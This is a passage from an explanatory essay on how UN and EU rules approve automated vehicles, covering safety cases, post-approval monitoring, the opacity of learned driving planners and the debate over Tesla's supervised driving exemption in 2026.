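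Two older texts, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping and EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, use a similar benchmark. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that neither defines risk or safety. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users is higher than with a competently and carefully driven car. Read literally, "overall" would allow a car to be somewhat more dangerous to pedestrians if it protected its passengers much better. The definition doesn't exclude that argument, though an official would be unlikely to accept it.

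### From a table of distances to a file of arguments

UN Regulation No. 157 contained rules that anyone could read. In an earlier version, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the minimum following distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap from a table. At 60 km/h the gap is 1.6 seconds, which gives 26.7 metres. RSS would require about 29 metres at that speed, assuming a response time of 1 second and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. A reviewer who thinks 26.7 metres is too short can propose another number.

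According to a co-chair of the drafting group, in the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new instruments rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The requirements that Sidley quotes from the January 2026 draft are broad. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when it can't avoid one it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Such wording can still exclude some designs. For example, Uber's emergency rules in Tempe would have broken the second requirement, because they allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the crash.

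The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout a vehicle's life. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. Such auditors could have asked Uber why it went from two operators to one when it already knew that some were using their phones. But because these audits examine the organisation, they can miss a bad driving rule written by a well-run company.

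The safety case must connect claims about the vehicle to evidence. The manufacturer starts by describing the operational design domain in terms of geography, road type, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible, for instance by comparing a simulated manoeuvre with the same manoeuvre on a track. The authority judges whether the test environments are suitable and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

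The system must also comply with traffic law. In feedback on draft approval rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, objected to checking compliance with another country's traffic law only through an audit. It wanted tests on that country's roads, and proof that a car recognises a border and adapts to the traffic rules on the other side. It also complained that the draft required cars to anticipate danger but did not explicitly assess whether they do. British driving examiners look for this anticipation when a driver passes a parked van and a child might run out.

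After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities, and each vehicle must carry a recorder. The European Commission has proposed simple indicators for this stage, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Researchers tested them on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These measures could reveal a trend across a fleet, but they are too weak to judge a single drive. Engineers write the same quantities into formal driving rules, so readable numbers may be used to monitor vehicles after approval even though the regulation sets no such limits before it.

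An assessor may also have trouble matching requirements to checks. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 had no assessment provision and some assessment provisions had no matching requirement. The paper asks whether to align the assessment section, simplify it or remove it.

### What an assessor can ask about the decision logic

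The UN draft doesn't mandate any particular technology, and none of the duties that Sidley lists obliges a manufacturer to build a planner that people can read, or to hand over a network's weights. The most specific request for decision logic appears in a July 2021 draft of the annexes to the EU regulation, by the European Commission (2021). Its list of documents includes:

- a statement by the manufacturer that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks;
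- an outline of the software architecture;
- the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined".

The Commission's Joint Research Centre added in a comment that descriptions of the car's responses must be quantitative, and gave maximum acceleration and deceleration in normal driving as an example.

A block diagram could satisfy the second item. The third is awkwardly worded, but it appears to require the manufacturer to explain how it established that the software carries out the intended logic. The Waterloo team could answer with its 346 rules and 683 labelled scenes. The maker of a learned policy would probably describe its training data, training rewards and test results. Both answers seem to fit the wording, but only the Waterloo team's lets the assessor look up why the car stops at a particular line.

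Regulators know about this gap. In October 2026, Japan presented a paper on end-to-end systems to the UN group, again summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The paper warns that people can see little of how such a system decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan wants the group to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the text if necessary.

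The Netherlands has proposed requiring an "AI management system" that would cover how a company handles data, develops and tests models, and controls changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid the need for test procedures for specific AI products and for new approvals when models are updated. That would save a lot of work, but Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software update, so an authority would need good reason to trust a company's own checks on each release.

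The UK and its approval authority are considering another proposal, to separately approve driving systems that a supplier sells to several carmakers. Auditors could then assess each system once instead of once per model, but the system's logic could become harder to see, even for the carmaker. The proposal acknowledges that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

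### Giving way to pedestrians, argued without the weights

The University of York publishes patterns for arguing that an autonomous system is safe. A simplified and invented example shows how such an argument might work for a learned policy. The cars drive on city streets with a 30 mph limit, by day and night, but not in snow. The manufacturer claims that they give way to pedestrians at marked crossings at least as well as a competent and careful driver. It supports this with five smaller claims:

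1. *The car detects the pedestrian early enough.* At 30 mph, with a half-second response and gentle braking of 4 m/s², it needs about 29 metres to stop. The evidence is the detection rate beyond that distance, with separate figures for darkness, rain, children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles.
2. *The planner gives way to a pedestrian it has detected.* The evidence is 30,000 simulated encounters and 300 runs on a track with a moving dummy.
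3. *The simulator is accurate enough.* Engineers repeat the 300 track runs in simulation and compare where the car stops.
4. *If the planner fails, a separate emergency brake reduces the harm.* Engineers delete the pedestrian from the planner's input and record the impact speed.
5. *The manufacturer will find out if the main claim is false.* The evidence is a list of events that the recorder saves, such as hard braking near a crossing, and a procedure for reporting them.

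Assessors don't have to read the neural network's weights, because all the evidence concerns what the car detects and does. They can still question that evidence. If the car gave way in all 30,000 simulated encounters, its true failure rate is below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, but only for encounters like the simulated ones. If every simulated pedestrian walks at a steady pace, the result is little evidence of how the car would respond to a child who stops halfway and turns back. Assessors should also ask which system stopped the car in the track runs, since an emergency brake can hide a planner's failure to respond to people, as it did in Motional's cyclist test.

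The weakest step is inferring from the tested cases how the system will behave in untested ones. One end-to-end model had learned to treat a car directly ahead as a sign of a red light. If a planner had learned a similar shortcut at crossings, and every simulated scene contained the cue it relied on, it would pass every run. An assessor who can't see the shortcut has to guess which cue to remove to expose it.

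A readable rule would help with the second claim. If a verified runtime checker blocks any plan that takes the car onto a crossing while a pedestrian is there, the manufacturer can submit a proof that covers every position in its model, and the assessor can check the model's assumptions. The proof wouldn't help with detection or simulator accuracy. A safety case can include such a proof, but the published summaries of the UN rules don't mention extra credit for one. The manufacturer would benefit mainly by having less to simulate and finding the cause of a reportable failure sooner.

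### The EU's regulation of 2022

The EU already had approval rules for driverless vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets procedures and technical specifications for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It is narrower than the UN regulation, which also covers, for example, cars that drive themselves on a motorway and hand control back to a person when necessary. It is also more specific in places. Nolte and colleagues note that it and Regulation No. 157 contain technical requirements such as deceleration values and speeds for certain scenarios. Even so, the Commission's research centre later published a separate guide, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its own approval system soon.

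The most critical recent analysis of the EU rules is by Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, published in November. He argues that the regulation deals with opaque systems in three ways:

- It confines them to an operational design domain.
- It tests the behaviour of the whole system in scenarios, not the mechanisms of particular components.
- It relies on road testing and on surveillance after sale, so that testing and deployment are no longer clearly separate.

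Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty about these vehicles. Regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology once the cars are on the road, which makes the public subjects in an experiment.

His analysis starts from three commonly cited sources of opacity in algorithms: company secrecy, readers' lack of technical training, and the complexity of the mathematics. He adds a fourth, the behaviour that emerges when a vehicle interacts with an open environment. A legible planner would reduce the opacity caused by complex mathematics, and perhaps by readers' lack of training, but not the opacity caused by these interactions. An engineer can know exactly when a car will pull out at a give-way sign and still not know how impatient drivers behind it will react.

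Some uncertainty would remain under any approval system, because no affordable amount of testing can show that fatal crashes are very rare. Eriksson's criticism is strongest when officials put off a question they could have resolved before approval, as they did with Cruise's pull-over rule.

### Why regulators prefer outcomes

Regulators had practical reasons for not prescribing the logic. The UN group needed a text that would suit both countries with type approval and countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It also wanted to keep countries from writing different rules. A text that doesn't specify the technology can cover a planner made of written rules, a single network or a mixture, and doesn't become obsolete when the industry changes its designs.

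Another reason is that exact rules are hard to write for varied traffic. A table of following distances works for a car that stays in its lane. But a regulator who wanted equally exact rules for vans, ambulances, merging traffic and hesitant pedestrians would have to write hundreds of them, and would meet the same exceptions and conflicts as the researchers who tried to formalise the Highway Code.

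The drawback is that manufacturers and officials now set much of the standard in private. Anyone could read the figure of 26.7 metres in the old table and object to it. Under the new approach, the manufacturer uses its safety case to propose a distance or offer evidence that its network keeps a suitable one, and an official accepts or rejects it.

### Tesla's exemption

Tesla's system, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now Tesla Assisted Driving, steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads while the driver watches. Its planner is a learned policy. Because a person supervises the system, it is legally driver assistance, so Regulation No. 185 and the EU's 2022 regulation do not apply. UN Regulation No. 171 applies instead, and under it drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control".

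The system doesn't fully comply with Regulation No. 171 either, so Tesla needed an exemption. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, describes the route, Article 39 of the EU's general regulation on vehicle approval:

1. A national authority tests the system and grants a provisional approval for its own country. The Dutch authority, RDW, did this on 10 April 2026.
2. Other countries may recognise that approval. Twelve had done so by early December, most recently Italy.
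3. The European Commission drafts a decision for the whole EU.
4. The member states vote on it in a technical committee. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the population.
5. If they approve, Tesla can offer the system throughout the EU. If they reject the draft, the national approvals expire after six months.

Ford had already used Article 39 for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, according to RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*.

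The three sets of rules ask for different things.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Article 39 exemption (Tesla) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The system, while it is on | The system | The driver, with assistance |
| Safety benchmark | A competent and careful driver | No more overall risk than with a carefully driven car | At least as safe as the rules it departs from |
| Who decides | An approval authority | An approval authority | A national authority, then a vote of member states |

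The benchmark in the last column comes from European Commission guidelines on exemptions for automated functions, which require a description of the tests and their results. *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (EV Magazine, 2026) reports that RDW based its approval on more than 1.6 million kilometres of driving on public roads.

The test distance of 1.6 million kilometres is about a million miles. By the estimate in the original RSS paper, human drivers have roughly one fatal accident every 30 million miles, so even a perfect record over the test distance would be almost no evidence about the rate of fatal accidents. A supervised test also measures the driver and the system together. It would be more useful to know how often drivers had to intervene, how quickly they reacted, and what would have happened if they hadn't intervened.

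### The objections and the replies

RDW says that the system, used correctly, makes "a positive contribution to road safety". ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* replies that no public evidence supports this. According to ETSC, independent research has found that this kind of assisted driving adds no benefit to that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. The letter also cites two federal investigations of the American version, one into running red lights and the other into a failure to warn drivers. A June 2026 ETSC news article cited a Reuters report that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data.

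RDW responds to concerns about autonomy by saying that the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains legally responsible and must be ready to take over at once. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) reports this response and ETSC's call for countries to wait for evidence from Dutch roads. RDW's position settles who is liable, but not whether people can supervise a car that nearly always drives well. Uber's operator in Tempe was also responsible for watching the road, and ETSC's *Briefing* warns of cars that appear to drive themselves but need perfect human supervision.

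The clearest dispute is about speed. In Europe, Tesla offers a "Speed Offset", which originally let the car exceed the posted limit by up to 50%. On a 50 km/h street, the car could therefore drive at 75 km/h, which would increase its braking distance from 12 metres to 27, assuming it brakes at 8 m/s².

The Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's main roads, wrote in April that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation. It recommended voting against the system unless the feature was removed, according to World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*. A different agency casts Sweden's vote, and it told Reuters in June that it was still assessing the matter, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Denmark and Estonia approved the system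 on the grounds that drivers remain responsible, and Denmark's road authority said this includes responsibility for speed, according to Just Auto.

Tesla responded mainly by changing the product. It cut the maximum offset to 10%, dropped the name Full Self-Driving in Europe and tightened its monitoring of drivers. Jakobi adds that the offset now resets to zero whenever the car starts, and that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. On the 50 km/h street the car can now drive at up to 55 km/h, and its braking distance is under 15 metres. Tesla reduced the offset but didn't remove it, which falls short of what the Swedish road administration asked for.

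Officials could argue about the speed offset because it is an explicit setting around a learned planner, and anyone can read "50%" and object. If the network had instead learned from human drivers to go 8% over the limit, no menu would show it, and officials would need test drives to find out. Because the readable setting didn't make approval easier, a manufacturer could wrongly conclude that it should leave as few such settings as possible.

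### The vote and the evidence behind it

The committee met on 5 May but did not vote, and discussion continued through the summer. A vote is possible on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). France, one of the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) calls French support crucial because most of the countries that have approved the system are small. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects approval in December. Germany, which has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, had not recognised the Dutch approval by early December. Jakobi also reports that the Commission said in a letter that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

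ETSC's *Letter Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if Tesla's exemption passes, EU law obliges the Commission to propose matching changes to Regulation No. 171. Those changes could extend the exception to every manufacturer. ETSC objects that the committee meets in private and that outsiders have no formal opportunity to ask questions or give their views.

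Outsiders can follow the UN negotiations fairly well because the working groups publish their drafts, amendments and disagreements. They can see much less of the evidence about a particular vehicle. For Tesla, they know the distance driven in testing, the speed setting and the list of countries that agreed, but not the test results behind RDW's safety claim. The UN rules require manufacturers to give the safety case and later incident reports to the authorities, rather than to publish them.

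American investigators published reports that made it possible to trace Uber's one-second pause and the remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus. ETSC wants independent investigations in Europe too, with public findings that other manufacturers and regulators can learn from. France has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and attend promptly to drivers' feedback.
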